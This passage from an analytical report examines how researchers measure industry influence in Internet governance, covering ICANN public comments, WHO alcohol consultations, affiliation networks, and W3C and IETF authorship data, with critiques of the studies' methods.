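Domain Incite reported that ICANN's chief executive decided to go ahead after briefing the Board at a workshop in Marrakech. The Board did not vote, and the parties signed on 30 June 2019, 27 days after the staff report. In November the Board rejected Namecheap's request. Domain Incite's *Four big developments in the .org pricing scandal* quotes the Board as saying that ICANN's values did not require it "to accede to each request or demand made in public comments".

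Namecheap then took the case to an independent review panel, and the news site BTW Media has followed it to July 2026. In December 2022 the panel ruled that removing the caps was a policy decision, so the Board should have taken it formally, and that ICANN had not been open enough or explained itself adequately. It also found that ICANN had failed to address the cost of switching or the registry's possible market power. But the panel did not rule that ICANN had to keep the caps, and it did not treat the number of comments as binding. It could recommend action but not rewrite the contract. In November 2024 the Board reviewed the matter and formally left the contract unchanged, and in July 2025 a California court declined to turn the panel's recommendations into orders.

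The ruling also bears on McLaughlin's reply to the Berkman researchers, in which he treated the line between applying policy and making it as clear enough to disqualify three of their cases. ICANN relied on a similar distinction in 2019 when it called the .org contract a matter for staff, and the panel disagreed. An analyst who excludes "mere implementation" from a sample may therefore be accepting the institution's description of a disputed decision.

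The .org case is suggestive but incomplete evidence of capture. The change benefited the registry, which had helped to draft it, and opposition was nearly unanimous. But ICANN had already moved six older endings to the standard contract, and a wish for uniform terms could explain the decision without any pressure from the registry. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would still have to show that the Public Interest Registry pushed for the change and that ICANN would otherwise have kept the caps.

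### The .com contract in 2020 and 2024

ICANN consulted twice more on the contract for .com. In 2020 it proposed an amendment that would let Verisign raise .com prices, which had been frozen since 2012. ICANN received just under 9,000 comments. Murphy (2020), in *9,000 people tell ICANN they don’t want .com price increases*, noticed that almost 2,000 had the same subject line, which suggested that they came from the Internet Commerce Association's form. The other 7,000 were harder to dismiss. According to a hostile account, CircleID's *A New Low for the ICANN Multistakeholder Process* (2020), staff acknowledged "near unanimous opposition" and went ahead with the amendment less than 24 hours after publishing their summary of the comments.

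When the whole contract came up for renewal in 2024, only 28 organisations or individuals commented. The draft resolution in the Board's briefing papers approved the renewal and stated that ICANN had considered the comments "even if they did not lead to changes" (ICANN, 2024). Comments had fallen by more than 99 per cent since the 2020 amendment to the same registry's contract, and ICANN kept its proposal both times. The 2020 amendment concerned a price rise, which is easier to campaign on than a renewal, so the fall is weak evidence that the public had become more content. Small numbers of comments are also normal. In February 2025, the Public Comment page listed six closed proceedings awaiting staff reports, which had drawn between four and 13 submissions each.

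### WHO's alcohol consultations

At WHO, a secretariat drafts documents for governments, which make the final decisions. In 2010 governments endorsed a global strategy to reduce the harmful use of alcohol. The secretariat held a web consultation in October and November 2019 on how the strategy had worked and what should follow it, and another in late 2020 on a working document for an action plan.

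Leung and Casswell (2021), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO’s Consultative Processes*, sorted the submissions to both.

| Type of respondent | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Known links to the alcohol industry | 43 | 63 |
| Civil society, including academics | 113 | 143 |
| Governments and intergovernmental organisations | 33 | 22 |
| Unknown | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 189 | 251 |

Submissions from the industry rose by 47 per cent and submissions as a whole by 33 per cent, so the industry's share rose only from 23 to 25 per cent. The two shares were also measured differently. In 2019 WHO published respondents' declarations of their ties to alcohol businesses. In 2020 it asked for declarations again but did not publish them, so Leung and Casswell had to identify ties from organisations' names and websites, and may have missed some that respondents had declared to WHO.

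The 63 included 48 trade associations, seven non-profits funded by the drinks industry, two producers and two retailers. An analyst who searched the list for the names of brewers and distillers would have found almost no industry presence.

#### Undisclosed interests

Of the 23 unknown respondents, 21 were think tanks in the Atlas Network, which describes itself as connecting more than 475 free-market organisations. Leung and Casswell found no clear link between them and the alcohol industry, but found that British American Tobacco had funded the network, according to the network's annual reports for 2016 and 2018. Later reports no longer listed donors. WHO's rules forbid engagement with organisations that the tobacco industry funds, but WHO did not ask respondents about tobacco until its third consultation, in July 2021.

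The industry's share in 2020 was 25 per cent if none of the 23 had links to it, and 34 per cent if all of them did. An analyst can calculate similar bounds for JTC 21, but here even the upper bound may be too low, because it assumes that all 143 civil society respondents are independent. Leung and Casswell note that few organisations fully disclose their funding. Industry funding may also matter less than it seems, since a think tank that opposes regulation on principle might send WHO the same response whether or not a brewer paid for it.

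#### Duplicates

Campaigns also affected the 2019 consultation, but most of the duplicate submissions came from the industry's critics. In *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy*, Rinaldi, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2021) found that only 161 of the 189 submissions were unique. Members and supporters of the International Organisation of Good Templars, a temperance movement, submitted its response 20 times. The Global Alcohol Policy Alliance's response arrived seven times, and two other health groups submitted the same text. On the industry side, three Caribbean trade bodies submitted the same response, which accounts for only two of the duplicates.

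Counting each text once therefore raises the industry's share in 2019. It is harder to decide whether to count the Atlas Network's 21 members as one respondent, because they may not all have sent the same text. Doing so lowers the upper bound for 2020 considerably.

| How the analyst counts | Industry | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, every submission | 43 | 189 | 23% |
| 2019, each text once | 41 | 161 | 25% |
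| 2020, known links only | 63 | 251 | 25% |
| 2020, all unknowns counted as industry | 86 | 251 | 34% |
| 2020, the same, with the Atlas Network as one respondent | 66 | 231 | 29% |

The right rule for counting duplicates depends on the purpose of the count. Counting all 20 organisations that sent the Good Templars' text is reasonable for measuring support, since each may have members who agree with it. Counting the text once makes more sense for measuring how many separate arguments reached WHO. In the .xxx case, where Muscovitch put the share of identical comments at about 80 per cent, the two rules would give totals that differ by thousands.

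### Comparing submissions with decisions

An analyst who compares submissions with a decision measures agreement, which can come apart from influence in either direction.

A few comments can have a large effect. In 2000 a Monaco banking association applied to run the domain ending .fin for the financial industry. The application met the technical and financial threshold, but five comments opposed it and one supported it. ICANN's evaluators cited the comments in concluding that the applicant did not represent global banking, and the bid failed. Those comments supplied a relevant fact. Thousands of .org comments also contained relevant arguments but did not change the contract. A simple tally would count .fin as a minor match between comments and decision and .org as a major mismatch, but it would not show why comments had an effect only in the first case.

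Agreement can also arise without influence, as the WHO consultations illustrate. Rinaldi and colleagues removed the respondents' names from the 2019 submissions and coded how each one framed the problem. Industry respondents and some governments tended to blame individual choices and to favour measures aimed at heavy drinkers. Campaign groups and academics more often wanted regulation for the whole population and global action, such as a binding treaty. In early 2020 Thailand and six other countries asked WHO's Executive Board for a working group on whether an international instrument was feasible. The Board instead ordered an action plan to implement the existing alcohol strategy.

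That result suited the industry, though it had sent fewer than a quarter of the submissions. But governments, including those of the United States, Australia and New Zealand, provided the opposition that defeated the proposal. The United States had argued as early as 2005 for engaging with the industry. The US position may reflect lobbying at home, exports or a general dislike of treaties, none of which would show up in a web consultation in Geneva.

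Governments have also pushed WHO to limit its contact with industry. In 2018 the secretariat proposed meeting the alcohol industry every six months instead of once a year. Twelve member states objected, and the meetings stayed annual.

The choice of which decision to study also matters. By the time ICANN publishes a contract for comment, the registry has already agreed to it, and by the time WHO publishes a working document, its Executive Board has already chosen an action plan over a treaty process. Counting responses to such a text misses the earlier choice, where agenda capture would have most of its effect. A stronger design would take the requests that only one side made and check whether they appear in the next draft but not in the one before the consultation. Even this design would miss some exchanges. In June 2021, for example, WHO met online with the alcohol industry about the action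 plan and published the agenda, but no minutes or list of participants.

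## ICANN: shared affiliations and the language of meetings

Because public comments arrive only after ICANN has a proposal, researchers have also studied the people and meetings behind its decisions. One study mapped the organisations that decision-makers had in common, and another counted the words that ICANN's stakeholder groups used over ten years of meetings. Both concluded that an entrenched elite dominates ICANN. The Internet governance researcher Nicola Palladino co-wrote both studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

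### From shared memberships to ties

A two-mode network links people to the organisations they belong to. It contains no direct ties between people, so the analyst derives them by connecting any two people who share an organisation. In the invented example below, a 1 marks a membership.

| Person | Registry | Engineers' association | Campaign group | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
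| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe all work for the registry, which gives three ties. The association links Chloe to Dev, and the campaign group links Dev to Eva, for a total of five. To find the ties in a large network, a computer multiplies two people's rows column by column and adds the products. For Chloe and Dev the sum is (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1, so they share one organisation. For Ana and Eva the sum is 0, so they share none.

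Density is the number of ties divided by the number possible. Five people could have 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 ties, so the density here is 0.5. A person's degree is the number of ties they have.

Betweenness centrality is a score for how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) ÷ σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between persons s and t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through person v, and the sum covers every pair that excludes v. Ana and Ben can reach Dev only through Chloe, and they can reach Eva only through Chloe and then Dev. Chloe lies between four pairs (Ana–Dev, Ana–Eva, Ben–Dev and Ben–Eva) and Dev between three (Ana–Eva, Ben–Eva and Chloe–Eva). Excluding either of them leaves four people, who form six pairs, so dividing by six gives Chloe 0.67 and Dev 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dev has no more ties than Ana, but he scores higher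 because he is Eva's only link to the others.

### Who drafted the IANA transition

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the Internet's core registries, including the master list of domain endings and the pool of network addresses. ICANN ran it under a contract with the US government. In 2014, after Edward Snowden had exposed American mass surveillance, the US government offered to give up its oversight role, which it did in 2016. ICANN and the technical bodies that depend on IANA wrote the plan for replacing that oversight.

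According to ICANN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group Members*, the coordinating group had 30 people from 13 communities, with two seats for ICANN's committee for individual users, four for the country-code registries and five for governments. These labels can omit members' other affiliations. Mohamed El Bashir, one of the two users' representatives, had also handled the transfer of Sudan's domain ending, founded the society that manages it, and sat on the council of the country-code registries, according to his biography in ICANN's *Meet the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group*. An analyst could reasonably code him as a user, a registry operator or civil society. CircleID's *What Defines a Stakeholder in Internet Governance* (2024) describes this as normal, with most people having enough roles to fit several groups.

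Palladino and Santaniello (2021), in *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, looked beyond stakeholder labels to the careers and affiliations of the people with decision-making power in the drafting groups. They coded the interests each person brought and mapped the organisations people had in common. They also included five non-voting staff members of the regional address registries, because staff contributions mattered in such a small team.

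*Multistakeholder Internet Governance Still Doesn't Live Up to Its PR*, Hill's review of the book, reports that 56 of the people who drafted the proposal had technical and operational interests, which the book calls a vast majority. If a different person held each of the 90 seats, that would be 62 per cent, and the share would be higher if some people held two. It also reports that US citizens held 20 seats, or 22 per cent. Americans are between 4 and 5 per cent of the world's population, so their representation ratio on that baseline is about 5, but it would be lower if the baseline were the organisations that actually use IANA.

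The affiliation data showed that voting members often had ties in several sectors at once, which blurred the boundaries between stakeholder categories. Palladino and Santaniello likened the result to "club governance", in which members of an elite share values and seek each other's recognition. They concluded that the transition, which gave ICANN's own community oversight of a function that ICANN runs, had strengthened the registries and the technical community and left civil society marginal.

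This verdict depends largely on who counts as a stakeholder. Palladino and Santaniello concede that the process could look inclusive and fair enough to someone who thinks IANA mainly concerns ICANN, the IETF, the address registries and their communities, but they think domain names affect far more people. A list of affiliations cannot settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about which baseline to compare the list against.

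The network also omits the US government, which may have mattered more than any member. It set conditions for the transition in advance, and Hill notes that leading participants worried about whether it would approve the result.

#### The reviews

Hill, a former senior official of the International Telecommunication Union who now campaigns on Internet governance, praised the data and used them to argue that the transition should not serve as a model. His criticisms were minor, such as wanting a longer history of multistakeholder processes and some discussion of ICANN's new independent review procedure. He is not a neutral reader, since his former employer is the intergovernmental alternative to ICANN. Oppermann, in a review with the same title as the book, also called the study valuable, but found that it repeats the Western bias it criticises. The study names some states and groups most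 of the others as "the developing countries". This also affects the coding, because a single category for most of the world hides any differences among its members. Neither reviewer recoded a sample of the participants, which would have shown how much the 56 depends on judgement.

### What a central position means

Someone in Chloe's position could be a broker who helps the registry and the campaigners understand each other, a long-serving volunteer who has collected affiliations over a career, or someone who uses her connections to advance her employer's interests. All three would have the same betweenness score. Textbooks treat a high score as a sign of the potential to control what passes through a network, and an affiliation list can't show whether a person uses that potential.

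Palladino has interpreted similar patterns in opposite ways. *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet* examines the 52 members of an expert group on AI that the European Commission set up in 2018. Palladino collected their current and past affiliations from CVs and websites and linked members who had an organisation in common. Shared affiliations connected 29 members in one network and seven people from private firms in another, while the other 16 shared no organisation with anyone in the group. Because members also held similar views in their writings, he concluded that the group brought together an expert community committed to fundamental rights. The IANA study, by contrast, treated shared backgrounds and a single shared discourse as signs of a club.

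Either reading may be right in its own case, but the networks don't show which. A critic could call it exclusion that five of the AI group's 16 unconnected members had civil society backgrounds, compared with three of the 29 in the main web. To tell a captor from a broker, an analyst would need to know what happened to proposals. If drafts moved towards the registry's position when Chloe took part but not when she was absent, that would suggest she was serving the registry. A volunteer's centrality should instead rise with years of service, which the analyst can check by comparing people who joined at the same time.

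The results also depend on which organisations the analyst counts. If the analyst added ICANN itself to the invented example as an affiliation shared by all five people, every pair would have a tie, the density would rise to 1 and everyone's betweenness would fall to 0. Real data can have a milder form of this problem. Most members of one cluster in the AI group were linked through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body with several hundred thousand members, many of whom never meet. An organisation with 30 people on the list creates 435 ties, so one organisation can shape the whole map. Analysts can reduce the problem by giving less weight to ties that come from large organisations, or by counting a tie only if two people belonged at the same time, since two people who worked at IBM a decade apart may never have spoken.

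Leaving people out distorts the scores of those who remain. Without Chloe, the example network splits into two pairs, Ana with Ben and Dev with Eva, and Dev's betweenness drops from 3 to 0 although his actual ties are the same. The IANA study covered only people with decision-making power, so it left out outsiders who could speak but not vote. Some of them may have connected the drafting groups to governments or campaigners.

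### Ten years of transcripts

Affiliations do not show what people say to each other. To study that, van Klyton, Arrieta-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance*, collected about 5.8 million words of transcripts from meetings that ten ICANN bodies held from 2011 to 2020. The ten were the council of the GNSO, ICANN's policy group for generic domain endings, and nine groups within the GNSO that represent registries, registrars, trademark owners, Internet providers, other businesses and non-commercial users.

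They expected the dominant groups to rely on three kinds of talk. In "participatory evangelism", the groups praise participation while offering little real power. In "quiet politics", which is close to agenda capture, they use technical complexity to keep awkward issues out of sight. In "glorification of the status quo", they present the current arrangements as a success that nobody should disturb.

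Van Klyton and colleagues measured this talk with DICTION, a program that counts how many words in a text appear on each of 31 lists and combines some of the counts into further scores. They chose 13 of its 40 variables and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few combined ones that retain as much of the variation as possible. Three components accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation, and the researchers matched each one to a kind of talk.

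The match is less convincing for quiet politics. DICTION's "Insistence" score rises when speakers repeat the same nouns. The researchers predicted that quiet politics would go with low Insistence, because people who keep returning to an issue keep it visible. But Insistence is one of the two variables that define the quiet-politics component, and higher Insistence raises the component's score. The researchers also treated high Insistence as evidence both for and against domination. They read the council's high score as a sign that dominant groups had narrowed the debate, but later took a negative link between Insistence and hegemony as confirmation of their theory.

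The word lists fit ICANN badly as well. The list for Satisfaction includes "thanks", "welcome" and "secure", the one for Cooperation includes "network" and "exchange", and the one for Rapport includes "consensus" and "approve". These are everyday words at a body that manages Internet names by consensus, and a polite chair will raise the Satisfaction score. Van Klyton and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made word lists lose validity in specialised fields and ignore word order. They tried to build their own list of market terms, but it did not produce useful results.

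They also concluded that the registries' group had the profile most similar to the council's, which suggested that it led the debate there. The paper's table of average scores does not support this. The distance between two groups can be measured as the square root of the sum of their squared differences on the table's 12 scores. By this measure, the groups closest to the council are the non-commercial users (4.3) and their parent group (4.4). The registries are eighth of nine (5.6), ahead of only the registrars (6.3).

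Much of the registries' distance from the council comes from one variable, their very frequent use of words such as "everybody" and "always". Without it they are third closest, still behind both non-commercial groups. The non-commercial users are also nearest to the council on the three components. The researchers base their claim on a much looser kind of similarity, that only the council and the registries scored above zero on all three components.

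### An index built from its own predictors

Finally, to connect language with power, Van Klyton and colleagues constructed an index of hegemony, HEIN, as a hidden variable estimated from observed ones. They then used a time-series model with 76 observations to predict each year's index from the previous year's index and that year's DICTION scores. They reported that Satisfaction, Commonality and Leveling Terms (words like "everybody" and "always") increased hegemony and that Insistence reduced it.

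The index and its predictors come from the same word counts. The researchers estimated HEIN from the most strongly correlated variables in the DICTION data, without listing them, and then used DICTION variables to predict it. Suppose an index is the average of Satisfaction and Leveling Terms. A regression of that index on all the word scores will give coefficients of 0.5 for those two and 0 for the rest, with a perfect fit, regardless of what anyone said or did at ICANN and whether or not either score has any connection with power.

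The real calculation is more complicated, so some coefficients may not follow from the construction. But readers cannot tell which, and none of them is evidence that language produces power. At most, the model describes which kinds of words rise and fall together.

Other details also weaken the result. The simpler version of the model has 15 predictors and a 10 per cent significance threshold, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results, and the researchers found four. One of these, for Satisfaction, has a standard error more than 50 times the coefficient, which is probably a misprint. The speaker's group made no detectable difference to the index, which fits poorly with a theory about dominant groups. Van Klyton and colleagues state that their models cannot test causation, yet they describe the word scores as having an "impact" on hegemony.

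Even with a sound index, the theory would be hard to refute. Low scores for Blame and Aggression count as evidence that the powerful have prevented dissent, but contented people would speak the same way. This is the problem Bachrach and Baratz identified with silence in New Haven. A fairer test would measure power outside the transcripts, for example by recording whose motions passed or whose wording entered the policy, and then check whether any kind of talk predicts it.

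### Undisclosed clients

Affiliation networks also depend on people disclosing their affiliations. In the invented example, if Dev does not disclose that he belongs to the engineers' association, his tie to Chloe disappears and the density falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Chloe's betweenness falls from 4 to 0, which makes her look unimportant.

ICANN has argued about such omissions for several years. People who join GNSO policy work file a statement of interest naming their employer and anyone they represent. The old form let them withhold a client's name if professional ethics prevented them from disclosing it, an exemption that mainly served American lawyers in private practice. In September 2025 ICANN's Board adopted a code without the exemption. Murphy (2025) reported in *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers* that lawyers who will not name their clients should no longer be able to speak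 at ICANN's public forums.

An earlier reform had failed over the same clause. A task force that began work in February 2022 agreed on everything except the exemption. A committee of the GNSO Council could not agree on it either and, according to the motion ICANN put to the council, went back to the existing wording so that the other changes could proceed. But registries and registrars, who control half of the council, objected that adopting the text would mean endorsing the exemption, according to the September minutes (ICANN, 2023). They voted the reform down in October, while the other half of the council backed it unanimously.

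The committee had checked 351 statements from two large working groups and reported that at most 0.03 per cent of members used the exemption. Murphy took this to mean a single person, but one in 351 is about 0.3 per cent, so the figure is probably a slip. It is also a lower bound on hidden clients, because it counts only people who openly claimed the exemption and misses anyone who wrongly answered that they represented nobody. Jorge Cancio, who represents Switzerland at ICANN, argued that even ten such people in a thousand would tarnish the whole system.

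Trademark lawyers and business groups opposed the new code, arguing that clients have a human right to legal representation and that naming a client could reveal a trade secret, such as a plan to apply for a new domain ending. Registrars and governments supported disclosure, and supporters pointed out that the United States already requires something similar of lobbyists. The registries and registrars are part of the industry that critics accuse of dominating ICANN, so their support for more openness is some evidence against the simplest version of that charge. However, disclosure would change little for them, since everyone already knows whom their employees work for.

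The code that ICANN (2025) adopted covers employment, clients, contracts, shareholdings and family ties. Anyone who cannot disclose an interest may listen to discussions of the issue concerned but not take part. Researchers must name the funders of relevant work, and trade association representatives must list the association's member organisations and provide information on its funding. Government representatives, however, need not say who has lobbied them. Affiliation data from the new statements would therefore still miss companies that work through governments, as industry delegates do openly at Codex.

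Group chairs enforce the code, and violators can be banned from future participation. At ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* session in May 2026, participants described problems with the statements. Each part of ICANN has its own form, and one publishes its statements as PDF files. Claire Craig, who spoke for the users' committee, said that many working-group members had reportedly not updated theirs. She also asked what happens when the doubt is about the chair. An analyst mapping affiliations from the statements would have to merge several forms for one person and could not assume that any of them was current.

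Avri Doria, a consultant, raised the harder case of consultants who are interviewing with a company they cannot name. She said consultants are always looking for work and may be tempted to please such a company. Greg DiBiase, who led the session for the Board, said that in his personal view the code concerns whom people represent, not whom they would like to represent. He said the Board would consider the case.

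## The IETF and W3C: authorship, mailing lists and working-group seats

ICANN's transcripts and statements of interest show who took part in a discussion, but seldom who wrote the resulting text. The IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises the technologies that web pages and browsers use, publish much more of their drafting process, including drafts, author names and email archives. Their databases also usually record each person's employer.

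The IETF's mailing-list archive is larger than the W3C's. By March 2026 it held about three million messages from almost 1,400 lists, according to Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing Internet Standards Data*, a working document for researchers who study standards bodies. They warn that counts of messages, authors or leadership posts do not directly capture influence, and that it is extremely hard to infer who sets the agenda, even from the messages' content.

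Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, to the IETF. A working group then decides whether to adopt it. Groups adopt about 20 per cent of drafts, and about 75 per cent of those become RFCs, the IETF's published documents. About 15 per cent of drafts therefore become RFCs by this route, and most of the rest fail at adoption, where the working group sets its agenda.

### Seats in W3C groups

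The W3C is a membership organisation that companies, universities and public bodies pay to join. Its working groups write the standards. New ideas often start in its community groups, which anyone can join.

Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, used the number of people an organisation places in each group as a proxy for its interests. They took the membership of 195 groups from the W3C's website in July 2024. Google had 693 representatives, about three times as many as Microsoft, and large companies supplied 69 per cent of the representatives from member organisations. Organisations headquartered in the United States supplied 65.7 per cent.

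Google's share depends on who is counted. Xavier and colleagues put it at 7.8 per cent of everyone in the groups, including thousands of people from outside the membership. Their figure of 2,245 people for the United States implies about 3,400 representatives of member organisations, and Google has about 20 per cent of those. Without Google, American organisations would still have about 57 per cent of the remaining representatives.

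Representation is more unequal in the groups that only members, staff and invited experts can join, where 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when every organisation has equal numbers to 1 when a single one has them all, was 0.68 in those groups and 0.44 in the open ones. The researchers suggest that the membership fee selects for larger organisations and those keener to influence standards.

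The researchers used topic modelling to find out what the members were interested in. This technique normally finds themes in documents by detecting words that tend to occur together. Here they treated organisations as documents and W3C groups as words, so a topic is a set of groups that the same organisations tend to join. They kept the 38 largest groups because small ones added mostly noise. They then tested how well topics estimated from some organisations predicted which groups others joined. Four to six topics worked best, and they chose five.

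| Area of focus | What its main groups work on |
|---|---|
| Web, ads and privacy | Core browser technology, advertising, limits on tracking |
| High performance | Graphics, machine learning and video in the browser |
| Credentials and Web of Things | Digital identity documents, connected devices |
| Accessibility | Use of the Web by people with disabilities |
| Payments | Online payment and secure login |

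The credentials area attracted the most organisations, but the web, ads and privacy area had by far the most representatives. The main browser makers, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, all concentrated there, as did Meta, Yahoo and several advertising firms. Many of the most active proposals in the community group that incubates new browser features were designed to protect privacy while still letting advertisers measure what users do. A critic could reasonably call this an agenda that suits the advertising business, although the count covers only where firms sent people, not who proposed each item.

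Agenda capture requires a common interest, and Xavier and colleagues tested for one. They measured how similar each sector's members were in the groups they joined, and compared the result with random sets of organisations. Only large companies were significantly more similar than the random sets. Universities narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.57 per cent against a limit of 0.56, so the contrast between large companies and universities is weak. Companies may also join the same group to oppose each other, so similar membership does not prove a common interest.

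W3C groups decide by consensus, and each organisation has one vote however many people it sends. Extra representatives can still make support look broader and help a company coordinate its work across groups. However, 91 per cent of the organisations placed more than half of their people in a single area. Xavier and colleagues conclude that the W3C is a patchwork of separate projects, in which smaller organisations can matter in groups that the largest firms ignore. An organisation's share of representatives across the whole consortium is therefore a poor guide to its influence on any particular standard.

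### An early count of emails

For *The WebStand Project* (2010), Nguyen, Vion and colleagues collected 20,697 messages that 2,923 people had sent to eight public W3C mailing lists between April 2002 and April 2006. The lists dealt with XQuery and XML Schema, two technologies for searching and describing structured data.

People using Microsoft addresses sent 1,547 messages and people using IBM addresses sent 978, but IBM staff were named as authors on eight of the final standards and Microsoft staff on four. The researchers concluded that corporations seemed to dominate this work. The author lists support that conclusion better than the emails do. About 33 of the 39 people named as authors worked for companies, assuming nobody is counted twice, while Microsoft, IBM and Oracle together sent only 15 per cent of the messages.

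The project also exposed two problems with using email addresses to measure company participation. A company's total can reflect a single employee's activity. All 681 messages from the German company Software AG came from one person, who later left to found a business. Another 111 people wrote from Yahoo addresses, which don't show who employed them.

### Company shares of IETF authorship

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used the IETF's database to find the employers of people who wrote RFCs from 2001 to 2020. It counted each author once per affiliation per year.

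| Affiliation | Share of authors in 2020 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | about 12% | Largest in every year |
| Huawei | 7.1% | 9.7% in 2018, its peak |
| Google | 3.8% | None before 2006 |
| Nokia | 1.7% | 3.6% at its peak |
| Microsoft | 0.7% | 3.3% at its peak |
| Ten largest affiliations together | 35.4% | 25.6% in 2001 |
| Universities and institutes | 13.6% | 8.1% in 2001 |

McQuistin and colleagues interpret the rise in the ten largest companies' combined share, from 25.6 to 35.4 per cent, as growing centralisation. Their chart, however, follows the same ten companies throughout. If the two totals do too, part of the rise comes from choosing the ten with hindsight. Companies that were large in 2001 but later shrank would be missing from the 2001 total, making the earlier period look less concentrated than it was. Huawei's growth began in 2005 and Google first appeared in 2006.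 Together they held 10.9 per cent in 2020, more than the whole increase of 9.8 points, so the combined share of the other eight would have fallen slightly. Recalculating the ten largest separately for each year would show how much of the rise comes from this selection.

The way company names are cleaned also affects the results. Perkins and colleagues counted 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in the database as of May 2026, and missing some of them would understate the company's share. McQuistin and colleagues merged subsidiaries and companies that had combined, and counted Sun Microsystems as Oracle. This is sensible for recent years, but Oracle bought Sun only in 2010, so for 2001 it treats two independent firms as one. About 20 per cent of authors had no recorded affiliation.

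Over the same period, North America's share of authors fell from 75 to 44 per cent, while Europe's rose from 17 to 40 per cent and Asia's from 6 to 14 per cent. Africa and South America each accounted for about 0.5 per cent.

### The email network

Company shares do not show how much a body depends on a few individuals. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much of the same team, linked two people if one had replied to the other on an IETF list between 2000 and 2019, then ranked participants by betweenness centrality. The top 10 per cent sent 43.75 per cent of the emails. In each year of the 2010s, the top 10 per cent also wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of all drafts.

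The email figure is partly a result of the method, because people who send many replies form many ties and therefore rank highly. The share of drafts is better evidence because the ranking did not use authorship.

Khare and colleagues also removed the most central people from the network to see how quickly it broke up. In 2000–2004, removing about 5 per cent of participants cut the largest connected group by more than half. In 2015–2019 it took about 15 per cent, so the IETF had become less dependent on a small core of individuals. But the leading authors' affiliations remained concentrated in a few companies. Of the 915 people in the top fifth of the co-authorship network in 2015–2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, about 253 of them for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Because a company can replace an engineer who leaves, the network may still depend on these employers.

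A later study by Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023), *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy*, also found communication spreading out on the mailing lists. It compared ordinary participants, working-group chairs and the area directors who oversee the groups. Area directors were consistently less than 1 per cent of active participants. The researchers thought the increasingly diffuse hierarchy might make cooperation between its levels harder.

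### Which drafts a group adopts

RFC author lists include only people whose documents were published. Khare and colleagues also included unsuccessful drafts in their sample of 11,632, of which working groups had adopted 17 per cent. They used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a draft changes its odds of adoption.

Drafts were more likely to be adopted when an author was central in the email network or worked for Cisco, AT&T, Juniper or Alcatel-Lucent. They were less likely to be adopted when an author worked for China Mobile. Huawei, the second-largest employer of RFC authors in 2020, is not among the companies with a statistically significant effect. A company can therefore supply many authors without gaining a measurable advantage in adoption.

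The Cisco coefficient of 0.13 is hard to interpret on its own, because the researchers rescaled every variable by its standard deviation. If a fifth of drafts had a Cisco author, the coefficient would mean that adding a Cisco author raises the chance of adoption from 17 to about 22 per cent, which would be a real advantage but not control.

The model also predicts poorly. Given one adopted and one rejected draft picked at random, it scored the adopted one higher 60.5 per cent of the time using affiliations alone, and 74.4 per cent using all the characteristics, including the wording of related emails. Guessing would be right half the time.

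Khare and colleagues write that influential authors and affiliations increase a draft's chances of adoption, but their data show only a correlation. Experienced engineers may write better drafts, and Cisco may employ more of them. A fair test would need a measure of a draft's quality that does not depend on who wrote it.

A working-group chair decides whether a group has reached "rough consensus", which the IETF does not formally define. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of chairs had been in the top fifth of the email network in the year before their appointment, and that their centrality rose further afterwards. An analyst could check whether groups adopt more drafts when the author and the chair share an employer. This would require reconstructing who chaired each group and when, from records that Perkins and colleagues describe as sometimes incomplete. Many groups now have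 two or more chairs, which Barnes and colleagues suggest may partly be a precaution against conflicts of interest.

### Does commercial participation slow consensus?

None of these counts shows what the IETF would have done if fewer companies had participated. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) comes closest because it uses a comparison group within the IETF, and it has the strongest design of the studies described here.

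The IETF publishes standards-track RFCs, which specify how to implement a protocol and carry its endorsement, and informational and experimental RFCs, which Simcoe calls nonstandards and which carry no endorsement. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group. A company whose technology becomes the standard can gain a head start or royalties, so firms have good reason to fight over standards but little reason to fight over nonstandards, which bind nobody. The time nonstandards take to publish therefore provides a baseline for delays with ordinary causes, such as a slow chair or a difficult technology.

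Simcoe measured commercial participation by the share of email domains on a group's list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before someone submitted the draft. He called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. His sample was 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, and he followed them until 2008. In simplified form, he estimated:

T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + controls

T is the number of days a draft took, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for a nonstandard, and D is the commercial share. As D rises, β captures any slowdown common to both kinds of document, and τ captures the extra slowdown for standards alone. Simcoe attributes the extra slowdown to conflict over who gains. Invented figures for two groups show the arithmetic.

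| | Group with 50% commercial share | Group with 80% commercial share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandards | 550 days | 610 days | 60 days |
| Standards | 700 days | 994 days | 294 days |
| Extra delay for standards | | | 234 days |

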